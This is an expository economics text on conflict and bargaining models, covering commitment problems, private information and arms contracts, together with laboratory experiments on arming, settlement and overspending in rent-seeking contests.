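Suppose two parties face the same dispute in two periods, and each starts each period with 5.5 units. A fight destroys half of the pie in that period. If the parties settle, they have to arm again for the next negotiation, so each spends 1.83 units and receives 3.67 in each period, or 7.33 in total. But if they fight in the first period, the winner controls all 11 units in the second and does not need to arm.

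Suppose party 1 plans to attack while party 2, expecting to settle, has spent 1.83 units on arms. Party 1 puts all 5.5 of its units into arms, which gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning. Victory brings 1.83 units now and 11 later, so party 1 expects about 9.6 units from attacking, compared with 7.33 from settling twice.

Party 2 can't offer party 1 enough in the first period to prevent a fight. Even if party 2 handed over the whole remaining pie of 3.67 units and they settled on the usual terms in the second period, party 1 would have only 7.33. A better deal exists in principle, because without a fight the parties would have 3.67 units now and up to 11 later, for a total of up to 14.67, whereas a fight leaves the winner with 12.83 and the loser with nothing. But party 2 would have to promise most of the second period's output, and when that period came, it would do better to arm and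 renegotiate. This is the commitment problem, in which both parties would accept a bargain if they could rely on it, but one of them will have a reason to break it later.

If both parties reason as party 1 did, each puts everything into arms. That leaves nothing to share in the first period and gives each an even chance of winning 11 units in the second. Each therefore expects 5.5 units, less than it would have received by settling in both periods. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) likewise finds cases in which both countries would do better if they kept settling, but at least one gains by attacking if it expects the other to settle.

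The result depends on how much the parties value the future. If the second period counts for only 40 per cent as much as the first, the best attack is worth about 4.8 and settling twice is worth 5.1, so attacking is no longer the better choice. Patience therefore favours attack here, which reverses a familiar result about repeated games, in which patient players find it easier to cooperate because they have more future cooperation to lose. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000) that war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important, because a victory today brings a lasting advantage. The argument requires that fighting settles the dispute for good. If the loser can recover and rearm, the winner has to keep spending and attacking becomes much less attractive.

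Dividing resources more evenly between rivals can make the problem worse. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that rivals who settle tend to arm most heavily when they are equal, so equal rivals also have the most to save by eliminating each other. If war is only moderately destructive and the gains from trade are small, armed peace is stable only between sufficiently unequal countries. In a single period, however, they find that evenness helps sustain unarmed peace, because a poorer party is more tempted to attack. The effect of inequality therefore depends on whether the parties are already paying for arms and how long the dispute will last.

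Expected shifts in power create a related problem. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018) summarise the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that a party expecting to grow weaker may attack now, because its rival can't commit to honouring today's terms after growing stronger.

### Unequal power and commitment to a fight

Schaller and Skaperdas found a reason to fight that does not involve the future. In their model, each side makes an up-front investment, such as hiring lawyers and gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The sides can then pay more to fight the case in court, or avoid that cost by settling. Their investments still affect the terms of a settlement.

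Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of the stronger side's effort counts as much as four units of the weaker side's. The sides pay the same prices for investment and for effort in the fight, and investment has a moderate effect on strength (an exponent of one half in the formula for total effort). The model then gives:

| | They settle | They fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's up-front investment | 8.0 | 5.2 |
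| Weaker side's up-front investment | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Further cost to each side | 0 | 5.5 |
| Stronger side's share or chance of winning | 80% | 94% |
| Stronger side expects | 72.0 | 83.4 |
| Weaker side expects | 12.0 | 0.02 |

A weak side that expects a trial has little reason to prepare for it. If it expects to settle, preparing is worthwhile because it increases its share of the settlement without it having to pay for a trial. The stronger side therefore does better by committing to fight before either side invests. But if the stronger side's effort counts only twice as much as the weaker side's, it prefers to settle, because its expected payoff is 55.6 from settling and 51.2 from fighting.

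Schaller and Skaperdas also considered the case where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the weaker side makes the offer, it keeps everything the settlement saves, and the stronger side almost always prefers to fight. They conclude that more balanced institutions, such as courts that don't favour employers over unions, make settlement more likely.

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2018 model, the stronger party may also want to commit to war, this time because it is richer. They assume that war damages the loser's property more than the winner's. Most of what the poorer party could win belongs to the richer one and would lose value in a war, so the poorer party arms less when it expects war than when it expects a settlement. The richer party may gain more from facing a lightly armed rival than it loses from the destruction.

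In both models, the stronger side has to commit to fighting before the parties arm. Once they have armed, both sides would do better to settle, and the stronger side would abandon its plan to fight if it could. Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that a party in this position would try to sabotage negotiations in advance.

### Private information

So far, the parties have known each other's strength and costs. Economists first explained costly conflict by dropping the assumption that they do. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning a fight over a pie of 8 units, so each expects 4 units before costs. Fighting would cost party 1 half a unit. It would cost party 2 either half a unit or 3 units, and party 1 thinks these are equally likely.

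Party 1 can make one offer. If it offers 3.5 units, party 2 accepts regardless of its cost, and party 1 keeps 4.5. If it offers 1 unit, party 2 accepts only if its cost is 3. Party 1 is then equally likely to keep 7 units or end up in a fight worth 3.5 to it, an average of 5.25. So it makes the low offer, even though this leads to a fight half the time and both parties would have gained from avoiding it.

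Party 2 can't solve the problem by announcing its true cost. A party with a high cost would also claim a low one, since party 1 would make a better offer if it believed the claim. Evidence that party 1 can check would help, but in the models of Schaller and Skaperdas and of Garfinkel and Syropoulos, parties can fight even with complete information.

### If the parties could enforce a promise not to arm

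All of these results assume that nobody can enforce an agreement about arms. Anbarci and colleagues limit their argument to such settings. Skaperdas (2007), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, goes further and argues that economics can explain civil war only if the parties cannot write complete and enforceable contracts. He attributes this inability partly to geography, ethnic and social distance, and foreign interference. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, partly attribute the high level of conflict in low-income countries to the lack of enforceable long-term arms contracts.

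If the parties in the eleven-unit game could bind themselves not to arm, they would keep all 11 units and could have 5.5 each instead of 2.75. The contract would have to cover arms as well as the division of the pie. If the parties in the two-period example could sign a permanent division at the start but could still arm freely beforehand, so much would depend on that one negotiation that each would put all 5.5 units into arms before signing. Each would then receive 5.5 units over the two periods, less than the 7.33 it would get from two separate settlements. Side payments and caps on arms could also limit the spending, but they too need enforcement unless each party gains by complying.

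Relative power would still matter under a fully enforceable ban on arms, because the parties would negotiate its terms knowing what would happen without it. In the version of the game where one party starts with 7 units and the other with 3, trade adds one unit, for a total of 11, and each party expects 2.75 if they arm. A ban that shares the savings equally gives each of them 5.5. The richer party ends up with less than it had at the start, but it still gains by signing because it would lose far more in an arms race.

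## Experiments in which people arm first and bargain second

The models in the previous sections assume that each party works out its best reply and cares only about its expected winnings. Experimenters can test this by having volunteers play a game with the same rules and paying them according to their results. Unlike in a real lawsuit or war, experimenters can set the prize, the odds and the damage from a fight exactly. The volunteers usually arm far more than is good for them as a group, but whether they spend more or less than the equilibrium level depends on the game.

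### The eleven-unit game with real players

Clarke and Sopher had 107 undergraduates at Rutgers University play the eleven-unit game for twelve rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. In four of the eight sessions, both players started every round with 5 units. In the other four, one player started with 7 and the other with 3, and the computer assigned these roles at random each round. Two sessions of each kind used the ratio formula, and two used the logit form with k = 1. Players in the logit sessions received a printed table of winning chances, because few people could work them out unaided.

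Once both players had bought protection, each demanded a whole number of units from the pie. If the pie could cover both demands, each player received what they had demanded. If it couldn't, each player could either accept what was left after the other's demand or stand firm. When both stood firm, the random draw decided who took everything. Each unit was worth two dollars, and the experimenters paid for one round chosen at random.

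The table compares the average choices with the equilibrium for risk-neutral players.

| Contest and starting units | Predicted protection | Average protection | Share of own units | Predicted payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 5 units | 3 | 3.33 | 67% | 2.50 | 2.12 |
| Ratio, 7 units | 3 | 4.38 | 63% | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Ratio, 3 units | 3 | 2.12 | 71% | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| Logit, 5 units | 4 | 3.28 | 66% | 1.50 | 2.16 |
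| Logit, 7 units | 4 | 4.60 | 66% | 2.92 | 2.85 |
| Logit, 3 units | 3 | 2.22 | 74% | 1.08 | 1.26 |

Clarke and Sopher conclude that most players over-invested, which is true by the standard of efficiency. In each of the four versions of the game, the average pair put about 60 per cent of its 11 units into protection. This spending caused almost all of the loss. Pairs lost only about a tenth of a unit per round to bargaining mistakes, such as demands that added up to less than the amount being divided.

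Compared with the equilibrium prediction, only players who started with 7 units clearly overspent. Players with equal endowments spent slightly more than predicted under the ratio formula, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they spent less than predicted under the logit form. Players with 3 units could not overspend, because they were predicted to spend everything they had, and about half the time they held something back. The result for players with 7 units also calls for some caution, because Clarke and Sopher report no significance tests for the unequal games and ran only two sessions of each version.

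Under the ratio formula, risk-neutral rich players would maximise their expected payoff by spending at most 3 units, whatever they believed the rival would spend, but they spent 4.38 on average. They lost little by overspending. Against a rival who spent 2, a player who spent 4 instead of 3 lowered their expected payoff from 3.60 units to 3.33, a loss of about 53 cents if that round counted towards their payment.

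Clarke and Sopher were surprised that the poor players spent so little. Under the ratio formula, however, spending little made sense given how much the rich players spent. If the rich player spends 4, a poor player expects 1.71 units from spending 3 and 1.67 from spending 2. If the rich player spends 5, the poor player does slightly better by spending 2 than by spending 3. A poor player loses more by holding back under the logit form, where the expected return against a rival who spends 4 is 1.08 units from spending 3 but only 0.60 from spending 2.

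Players with equal endowments should have raised their spending by a unit when the logit form replaced the ratio formula, but their average hardly changed. A simpler rule fits the data better, in which players spend two-thirds of their endowment on protection. This gives 3.33, 4.67 and 2 units for players with endowments of 5, 7 and 3, and each figure is within 0.3 of the average under both formulas. Players therefore seem to have paid more attention to their budgets than to the odds. However, the rule comes from these same results, so it needs a test on new data, and averages can hide large differences between individuals. The comparison between formulas is also imperfect, since the ratio sessions took place in April 2016 and the logit sessions in November.

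The players' insensitivity to the odds sometimes helped them. Under the logit form, players with equal endowments earned 2.16 units on average, well above the equilibrium payoff of 1.50, because both sides spent less on arms than would have maximised their own expected payoffs. If one player spent 3, the other could have raised their expected payoff from 2.50 units to 2.92 by spending 4, but players missed or declined this opportunity.

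The results also bear on the paradox of power, Hirshleifer's claim that poorer parties often gain ground in a conflict. Under the ratio formula, the contest should have removed the rich player's whole advantage. Rich players still earned 1.6 times as much as poor ones, though this gap was smaller than the 2.3 to 1 they started with. Under the logit form, the gap in earnings was almost the same as the gap in endowments. The rich earned more because they could buy more protection. Clarke and Sopher found that starting with 7 units brought no extra benefit once they accounted for players' spending and bargaining.

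### Why so many rounds ended in agreement

Clarke and Sopher predicted that every round would end in the random draw. About 40 per cent ended in an agreement instead. Equal players had both the lowest agreement rate, 36 per cent under the ratio formula, and the highest, 51 per cent under the logit formula.

The prediction of no agreements depends heavily on the rule that players deal in whole units. Suppose both spend 3, which leaves a pie of 5. Each expects 2.5 from the draw, so each demands 3. A player who gave way would get only 2, so neither does. If they could split units, they could take 2.5 each without either losing anything. Any two players who spend the same amount face this problem, because they always leave an odd number of units. Clarke and Sopher designed the game this way to keep an obviously fair division from influencing the players.

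A fight in this game also destroys nothing, so whatever one player gains from an agreement, relative to the expected value of the draw, the other loses. But a player who takes 2 units instead of an expected 2.5 gives up only one dollar in a round that has a one in twelve chance of counting, or about eight cents on average. A fairly modest dislike of risk is enough to make this worthwhile. For someone who values money by its square root, a certain 2 units is worth 1.41 and an even chance of 5 is worth only 1.12. The agreements are therefore weak evidence against bargaining theory in general, which allows risk-neutral parties to settle whenever they can divide the prize finely enough.

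Some of the 259 agreements need no special explanation, even within the whole-number game. In 68, one player gave way because the rival's demand left them more than they could expect from the draw. In another 59, one player gave way and accepted less than the draw was worth. In the remaining 132, the pie covered both demands from the start.

Clarke and Sopher considered two explanations for the surprising agreements. Players might dislike risk, or they might be generous and want their partner to go home with something. After the bargaining rounds, the experimenters measured attitudes to risk by having each player choose ten times between a safer and a riskier lottery. About two-thirds of the players showed some aversion to risk, but the number of safe choices did not correlate with their decisions in the bargaining game.

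This does not rule out risk aversion. Eighteen of the 107 players switched back from a riskier lottery to a safer one as the odds changed, which suggests they were confused or choosing carelessly. Clarke and Sopher also point out that twelve rounds of bargaining may have changed how the players approached the lotteries.

They then looked at how much players had spent on protection in rounds that later ended in those players compromising. They reasoned that a cautious player would buy more protection than predicted, and a generous one would buy less so as to leave a larger pie. Of the compromisers, 34.4 per cent had spent more than predicted and 34.1 per cent had spent less. But a player with 3 units could not spend more than the predicted 3, and so could be classed as generous but never as cautious. This biases the test towards finding generosity.

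If generosity led players to ask for less than predicted, rich players should have done so more often, since they had more to give. Under the ratio formula they did, by 25 per cent to 17. Under the logit form, the figures were 28 per cent for rich players and 26 for poor ones, too close to support the idea. Risk aversion also fits the spending figures poorly. It could explain why rich players bought so much protection under the ratio formula. But the computer reassigned the endowments every round, so largely the same people played both roles, and risk aversion would also have led them to buy more protection than they did when they were poor.

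### When heavier arms make a fight more destructive

Fighting doesn't shrink the prize in Clarke and Sopher's game, but most real conflicts destroy some of what is being fought over, and heavier weapons usually do more damage. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues tested whether this destruction makes people more willing to settle. They had 108 students at George Mason University compete in pairs for a prize of 100 experimental dollars per round. Each player bought between 0 and 5 units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose to cooperate or fight. After each round, the match had a 75 per cent chance of continuing, so matches lasted four rounds on average.

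If both players cooperated, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms in every round but had to pay for those arms again each time. If either chose to fight, the computer drew a winner using the ratio formula. The winner kept the surviving part of the prize in all rounds, and neither player had to pay for arms again.

The choice between cooperating and fighting comes down to a comparison of two costs. Let Y be the prize, n the number of rounds, w the price of a unit of arms, and D the share of the prize that a fight destroys. Player 1 owns a1 units of arms and player 2 owns a2. The payoffs for player 1 are

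cooperating: n · (Y · p1 − w · a1)

fighting: n · Y · (1 − D) · p1 − w · a1

Subtracting one from the other and replacing p1 with a1 / (a1 + a2) shows that cooperating is better when

n · Y · D > (n − 1) · w · (a1 + a2)

The left side is the damage that the players avoid by cooperating, and the right side is the cost of keeping both sets of arms after the first round. If a fight always destroys 10 per cent of the prize, the damage over four rounds is 40 dollars. With arms at 10 dollars each, upkeep costs 30 dollars for each unit the players own between them, so fighting is better once they own two or more. But if each unit of arms destroys another 10 per cent, the damage is 40 dollars per unit and upkeep is still 30, so cooperating is better however heavily the players arm. If arms cost 30 dollars each, upkeep rises to 90 dollars per unit and fighting is better again.

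Smith and colleagues ran all four combinations of price and damage.

| Damage from a fight | Price of arms | Predicted outcome | Predicted arms | Average arms | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each unit of arms | 10 | Cooperate | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| 10% for each unit of arms | 30 | Fight | 1 | 1.99 | 55.0% |
| Always 10% | 10 | Fight | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Always 10% | 30 | Fight | 3 | 2.65 | 69.8% |

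When arms were cheap, players chose to fight about half as often if heavier arms did more damage, and they bought roughly a fifth fewer arms. The share of players who chose to fight in all four of their matches fell from 44 per cent to 12 per cent. When arms were expensive, players also chose to fight less often if heavier arms did more damage, but the drop was smaller.

It is less clear that the link between arms and damage caused the change. A fight between two players with average arms would have destroyed about 61 per cent of the prize in the first treatment and 10 per cent in the third. Players may have been responding to the greater destruction, as they would in a model where the damage is fixed in advance. Separating the two explanations would need a treatment in which a fight always destroys about 60 per cent of the prize, whatever arms the players have bought.

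When damage rose with the amount of arms, cheaper arms reduced choices to fight from 55 per cent to 37.5 per cent. The price made no clear difference when damage was fixed. Smith and colleagues also claim that, in the fixed-damage treatments, each extra unit of arms made a player nearly 50 per cent more likely to fight, but that figure treats a raw regression coefficient as a percentage. The marginal effect in their table is less than 2 percentage points, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

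Even in the most peaceful treatment, many pairs fought when theory predicted they would settle because both players could expect to do better by cooperating. Players chose to fight 37.5 per cent of the time, and one player was enough to start a fight, so about 61 per cent of pairs would have fought if partners had chosen independently. Clarke and Sopher's players departed from theory in the opposite direction, often settling when it predicted a fight.

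### How far mistakes explain the spending

Smith and colleagues' players bought more arms than predicted in the two treatments where the equilibrium was 1 or 2, and fewer in the two where it was 3 or 5. Simple mistakes could produce this pattern. Someone who picks a number between 0 and 5 at random will average 2.5, so careless choices pull average spending toward that figure. When the equilibrium is 5, the upper limit, players can only err by spending too little. The same was true of Clarke and Sopher's poor players, who were predicted to spend everything they had.

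The overspending in Smith and colleagues' experiment may be smaller than it looks, however. When players cooperate and each unit of arms costs 10, each round is the basic contest for a prize of 100, in which each player spends 25 in equilibrium, enough for 2.5 units. But players had to buy whole units, and under the payoffs Smith and colleagues list, buying two units is as good as buying three against a rival who has bought either amount. Three units each is therefore also an equilibrium, and players bought 3.03 on average.

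The experimenters also rounded any loss up to zero and told players about this in advance. Earnings were negative about 30 per cent of the time in the treatments with expensive arms. The rounding made arms cheaper, because a player who made a loss did not pay their full price. Allowing for it makes two units each an equilibrium in the treatment where the paper predicts one unit each, which matches the average of 1.99. It also raises the prediction in the other expensive treatment from 3 to about 4, so players there underspent by more than the table suggests. Smith and colleagues checked whether players who had made losses later fought more often. They found no significant effect but did not dismiss the possibility.

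Mistakes cannot fully explain Clarke and Sopher's data. Their rich players chose between 0 and 7 units, so random choices would average 3.5. Under the ratio formula, careful players would choose 3, so no mixture of careful and careless players could produce the observed average of 4.38. Under the logit form, careful players would choose 4 and carelessness should have lowered the average, but it was 4.60. Something else seems to raise spending when people have more to spend.

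*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) gives stronger evidence for this. Each player divided an endowment between fighting and production. The winner, drawn by the ratio formula, kept their own output and decided how much of the loser's to take. The players could not negotiate, but if both spent nothing on fighting, they kept everything they had. In equilibrium, each player spends half of their endowment on fighting. Random choices would also average half, so carelessness alone would not move the average away from the equilibrium.

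The 76 players spent 63 per cent on average when they met a different opponent each round. Their spending started close to the equilibrium, at 52 per cent, and rose to 72 per cent by the tenth round. By then four out of five players were spending more than half, which is never a best reply for a risk-neutral player who wants only money.

Average spending rose because players who had been at a disadvantage in one round spent more in the next. Other things equal, a player whose chance of winning had been 20 percentage points lower than the rival's raised spending by about 6 per cent of the endowment, while players who had been ahead by the same margin did not cut back. Lacomba and colleagues note that moderate risk aversion could account for the average of 63 per cent, but it does not explain why spending kept rising.

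They also ran two variants to isolate the effect of a winner-take-all prize. In one, the winner automatically received everything, and players spent an average of 69 per cent of their endowments. In the other, players divided all the output in proportion to what they had spent, and they spent an average of 58 per cent. For a risk-neutral player, any given choice has the same expected payoff under both rules, and the best level of spending is 50 per cent in each. The winner-take-all prize therefore raised spending by almost a fifth, but it did not cause escalation by itself, since spending stayed roughly level over time in both variants.

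### Meeting the same rival again

In Lacomba and colleagues' experiment, repeated play made people more peaceful. When the same two people met for ten rounds, average spending fell from 63 per cent of the endowment to 38 per cent. But 25 of the 38 pairs never had a peaceful round, and they spent almost as much as strangers did. The other 13 pairs spent 6.5 per cent on average and stayed at peace for most of the game.

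Five of the peaceful pairs avoided fighting from the start. In the others, one player first had to risk spending nothing on arms while the rival was still armed. Peace followed such rounds 24 per cent of the time, but never followed a round in which both had armed. When the winner took relatively little from the unarmed player, peace followed in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when the winner took a lot.

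The players in this experiment received a new endowment every round, so no victory could remove a rival for good. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that a longer future encourages war when victory is permanent. McBride and Skaperdas tested that argument in the laboratory, and Smith and colleagues based their own game on that experiment. But repetition does not guarantee peace, even when victory is temporary. A 1998 experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith found little evidence that meeting the same opponent repeatedly led to lasting cooperation. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that this was because that game had no fully peaceful outcome and gave players no chance to show restraint after winning.

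The threat of destruction can also reduce spending on fighting. Lacomba and colleagues let the losing player destroy some or all of their remaining output before the winner could collect it. When the winner had to announce first what share they would take, strangers spent 46 per cent of their endowments on fighting rather than 63 per cent. Winners claimed about 65 per cent of the loser's output rather than almost all of it, because losers destroyed more when the winner asked for more. Despite the destruction, average earnings rose from 37 to 47 per cent of the endowment.

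The order of moves mattered. When losers had to decide whether to destroy output before they knew what the winner would take, spending fell only to 57 per cent and average earnings did not improve. The winner could not prevent the destruction by taking less, so the loser's power to destroy brought little benefit to either side. Spending still rose from round to round under both rules.

### Unequal power at the bargaining table

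Bargaining can fail even when nobody has paid for arms yet. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reversed the usual order by having players negotiate first and pay for a contest only if the talks broke down. An agreement saved the entire cost of fighting, and theory predicted no conflict. The 288 participants in Munich played 30 rounds each for a prize of 549 points.

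The players differed in how much they paid for each unit of effort in the contest. In some sessions, the costs were 4 and 5 points, so the players were nearly equal in strength. In others, the costs were 2 and 7, which gave the stronger player a 78 per cent chance of winning in equilibrium. Some pairs could accept or reject a division that the computer proposed, while in other pairs each player named the amount they wanted. The proposed divisions followed Nash bargaining and gave 305 and 244 points to nearly equal players, and 427 and 122 to very unequal ones.

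| How players could settle | Difference in strength | Rounds ending in conflict | Total cost of a fight | Equilibrium cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed division | Small | 33.6% | 318 | 271 |
| Proposed division | Large | 35.9% | 282 | 190 |
| Own demands | Small | 26.9% | 306 | 271 |
| Own demands | Large | 53.2% | 228 | 190 |

When players had a proposal in front of them, the difference in strength hardly affected how often they fought. When they had to name their own demands, conflict was twice as common between very unequal players as between nearly equal ones. Nearly equal players could settle on the obvious solution of splitting the prize roughly in half, but very unequal players had no obvious split because the stronger one could expect 332 points from a fight, more than half of the prize. Both might want to settle and still demand more than the whole prize between them. A proposal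 that reflected their strength removed this difficulty and reduced conflict from 53 to 36 per cent. For nearly equal players, a proposal seemed to make conflict slightly more common, though the difference was not quite significant at the usual level.

When players had a proposal to consider, the weaker player triggered conflict more often. In the very unequal game, this meant giving up a guaranteed 122 points for a fight worth about 27 on average. But a weaker player who accepted the proposal was sure to finish behind the stronger one, while fighting gave a 22 per cent chance of finishing ahead. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some players cared about their relative payoff. Once in a fight, players also spent more than the equilibrium amount in all four versions, even though effort could no longer improve their bargaining position. They overspent most, by almost half, when very unequal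 players had turned down a proposal, mainly because the weaker ones spent so much.

Other experiments suggest that conflict depends more on whether the proposed division matches the players' power than on whether their power is unequal. Herbst and colleagues cite work by Ke and others in which two equally strong players had first won a contest together as allies. Conflict between them rose from 24 to 55 per cent when the experimenters offered a 70–30 division instead of an equal one. Herbst and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sieberg and others in which players took turns making offers to divide a shrinking prize, and a lottery with fixed odds settled any disagreement. It found no clear relationship between unequal power and early agreement.

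Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith studied unequal power earlier, in a game where players divided the joint output in proportion to their fighting effort. According to Lacomba and colleagues, the results broadly supported the paradox of power. Clarke and Sopher report that players put less into fighting than the theory predicted. The game Durham and colleagues used had no winner-take-all draw or separate round of demands, so it cannot show whether people arm lightly when they have to bargain under the threat of losing everything.

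## Why people overspend in contests

In the bargaining games of the previous section, a player who bought a lot of protection may have wanted better odds in a fight or better terms in a settlement. Experiments on the fixed-prize contest leave only the first motive, because players cannot negotiate. Each player receives some money, spends any part of it on trying to win a prize, and keeps the rest. The computer usually draws the winner by the ratio formula. Against one rival, a risk-neutral player who wants only money should never spend more than a quarter of the prize (V/4), but most people do.

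### The size of the excess

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of this contest and found statistically significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess over the equilibrium level was 72 per cent. If two players each exceed V/4 by that much, together they spend 86 per cent of the prize's value, compared with half in equilibrium. The significant results ranged from 10 to 256 per cent above equilibrium.

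In seven of the studies, players lost money on average. In one of these, groups of four competed for a prize of 120. Players spent an average of 43.8 each, or about 175 per group.

Some players spend so much that even winning leaves them worse off. Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, had 184 students compete once in pairs for $8 and let them bid anything up to $10. Bids covered the whole range, and anyone who bid $10 was sure to lose at least $2. The average bid was $3.62, compared with an equilibrium bid of $2, and about four in five students bid more than $2. Across all students, the average earnings from the contest were 38 cents, instead of the $2 each would have expected at equilibrium.

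Overspending is also common in all-pay auctions, where the highest bidder wins for certain. But Sheremeta notes that in rank-order tournaments, which economists use to study competition between employees, average effort is close to the theoretical prediction.

### What makes the excess larger or smaller

Across the studies in Sheremeta's review, each additional contestant was associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the rate of overspending. One of those studies, an experiment by Lim and others, suggests why. It varied only the number of players and kept the prize at 1,000.

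| Players | Equilibrium spending each | Average spending each | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% |

Average spending hardly changed as groups got larger. Players in larger groups should have spent less, so the excess grew. With nine players, each could expect to win 111 but spent 326 on average.

The review also found more overspending where players had more money relative to the prize. In a comment on the review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016) reanalysed the same data and estimated that overspending peaks when players start with about 1.46 times the value of the prize, and then falls. One explanation is that a larger budget leaves more room for mistakes, but only up to a point, because few people will bid more than the prize is worth. Another is that players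 with a lot of money care less about winning more. Chowdhury and Moffatt could not tell which is right, partly because few studies gave players much more money than the estimated peak.

*Endowment Effects in Contests* (Price and Sheremeta, 2011) found that players overspent significantly more when they received one large sum for the whole experiment than when they received money each round.

Evidence on one-shot contests is weaker. Sheremeta's review found no significant difference in overspending between playing once and playing repeatedly. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, also accounted for differences between countries and estimated that overspending is about 45 percentage points higher in one-shot play than when players meet changing opponents over many rounds. But this estimate is based on only seven one-shot results, all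 from the United States and five from a single study.

Chowdhury and Marini compared countries by fractionalisation, the chance that two random citizens belong to different ethnic, linguistic or religious groups, and found that overspending was lower in more fractionalised countries. However, the data covered only five Western countries, and 26 of the 30 studies took place in the United States or Britain. Any other difference between laboratories in those countries could have produced the same result, and Chowdhury and Marini warn against drawing early conclusions from it.

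### The value of winning

People may enjoy winning for its own sake. Suppose each party values victory at w on top of the prize V:

payoff of party 1 = (V + w) · x1 / (x1 + x2) − x1

This is the basic contest with V + w in place of V, so equilibrium spending rises from V/4 to

x = (V + w)/4

With a prize of 100 and a w of 20, each party spends 30 instead of 25. In the production-or-protection model, replacing R with R + w likewise gives spending of (R + w)/4 each if the parties fight. In the eleven-unit game, a w of 1 unit would raise spending from 2.75 to 3 units each.

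Sheremeta measured this motive by asking people to bid for a prize of zero. They had to pay their bids, and the winner received nothing except the news that they had won. Someone who cares only about money should bid nothing. In his 2010 experiment, more than 40 per cent of players made a positive bid, and in the 2016 experiment 46.7 per cent did. In both experiments, players who bid more for the prize of zero also tended to bid more for the real prize, with a correlation of 0.31.

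Confusion probably explains some of these bids, since students who did worse on a quiz about the rules bid more for the worthless prize. Other students may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected them to. The test also can't distinguish the pleasure of winning from a dislike of losing.

The value people place on winning itself is unlikely to explain all of the overspending. An average bid of $3.62 would be the equilibrium of a contest for $8 only if winning were worth another $6.48 to each player. Players who valued winning that much should also have bid about $1.62 for a prize of $0, but more than half bid nothing. This calculation assumes that everyone values winning equally and that its value does not depend on the prize. Winning $8 may feel better than winning nothing, in which case bids for a prize of $0 understate how much players value winning the $8 contest.

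### Mistakes and noisy choice

A simple model of mistakes is the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. In its usual form, the probability of spending x is proportional to

e^(expected payoff from x / μ)

Here μ measures the noise. Players almost always choose the best option when μ is close to zero, and choose at random from everything the rules allow when it is very large. As in the bargaining experiments, noise moves average spending towards the middle of the permitted range, which in contests is usually above the equilibrium.

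Sheremeta tested in 2011 whether random choices could explain overspending by changing the most that players could spend. Four players competed for 120, so equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. With a limit of 60, random choices would average 30, and players spent an average of 29.3. With a limit of 40, random choices would average 20, and players spent 21.0. Overspending disappeared when the average random choice fell below the equilibrium. But the lower limit also made players poorer, which may have contributed to the fall in spending.

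Noise could also explain the result of one of the two studies in the review that found no significant overspending. Its players could spend at most 20, and the equilibrium was 13.5. They spent 9.4 on average, close to the 10 that random choices would average. Sheremeta offers the same explanation for the other study, but it fits less well. Players there spent 8.11 on average, close to the equilibrium of 8, whereas random choices up to the limit of 24 would have averaged 12.

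Mistakes cost little in this contest, which makes them easier to repeat. If the prize is 100 and a rival spends 25, a player who doubles their own spending from 25 to 50 lowers their expected profit from 25 to 16.7. Players also learn little from a single win or loss about whether they spent a sensible amount.

*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) tested how much information players need to correct their overspending. Groups of three played 60 rounds. In some groups one player won the whole prize, and in others the players shared it in proportion to their spending. Both rules have the same equilibrium for risk-neutral players. The table shows average spending relative to equilibrium after players had gained experience.

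| | Players saw only their own result | Players saw everyone's spending and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | 67% above | 13% above |
| Shared prize | Close to equilibrium | About 20% above |

When players shared the prize, each could work out from their own share how much the others had spent. In the winner-take-all version, they learned only whether they had won. Without further information, they never learned to spend less, and in later rounds most groups were still spending more than the prize was worth. When Fallucchi and colleagues let players choose whether to reveal their spending, they kept most of it private, and overspending stayed high.

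No belief about the rival justifies spending more than V/4, so misjudging the rival does not explain overspending. In the 2016 experiment, Sheremeta asked students to guess their rival's bid, and nine in ten had bid more than the best reply to their own guess. Those who expected a high bid also tended to bid high, although the best reply to a bid above $2 is a lower bid. They seem to have been trying to keep up with their rivals.

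### Spite and relative payoff

Trying to keep up makes sense for someone who cares about finishing ahead. Suppose party 1 subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own. Each percentage point of winning chance that it gains is now worth more, because its rival loses the same percentage point. The benefit of extra spending is 1 + r times as large, so equilibrium spending becomes

x = (1 + r)V/4

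If r is 0.2, each party spends 30 on a prize of 100. If r is 1, each party cares only about the difference between the two payoffs and spends 50, so their combined spending equals the prize. If r is negative, each party wants its rival to do well and spends less.

To measure how much students cared about their payoff relative to another person's, Sheremeta had them choose twelve times between $3 for each of two people and an unequal division. Some gave up part of the combined payoff to get ahead of the other person or to avoid falling behind. Students who did this more often tended to bid more in the contest, but the correlation was only 0.19. Mago and others classified 67 per cent of players in their experiment as seeking a higher payoff than their rivals and 51 per cent as valuing victory itself, using a model that included both motives.

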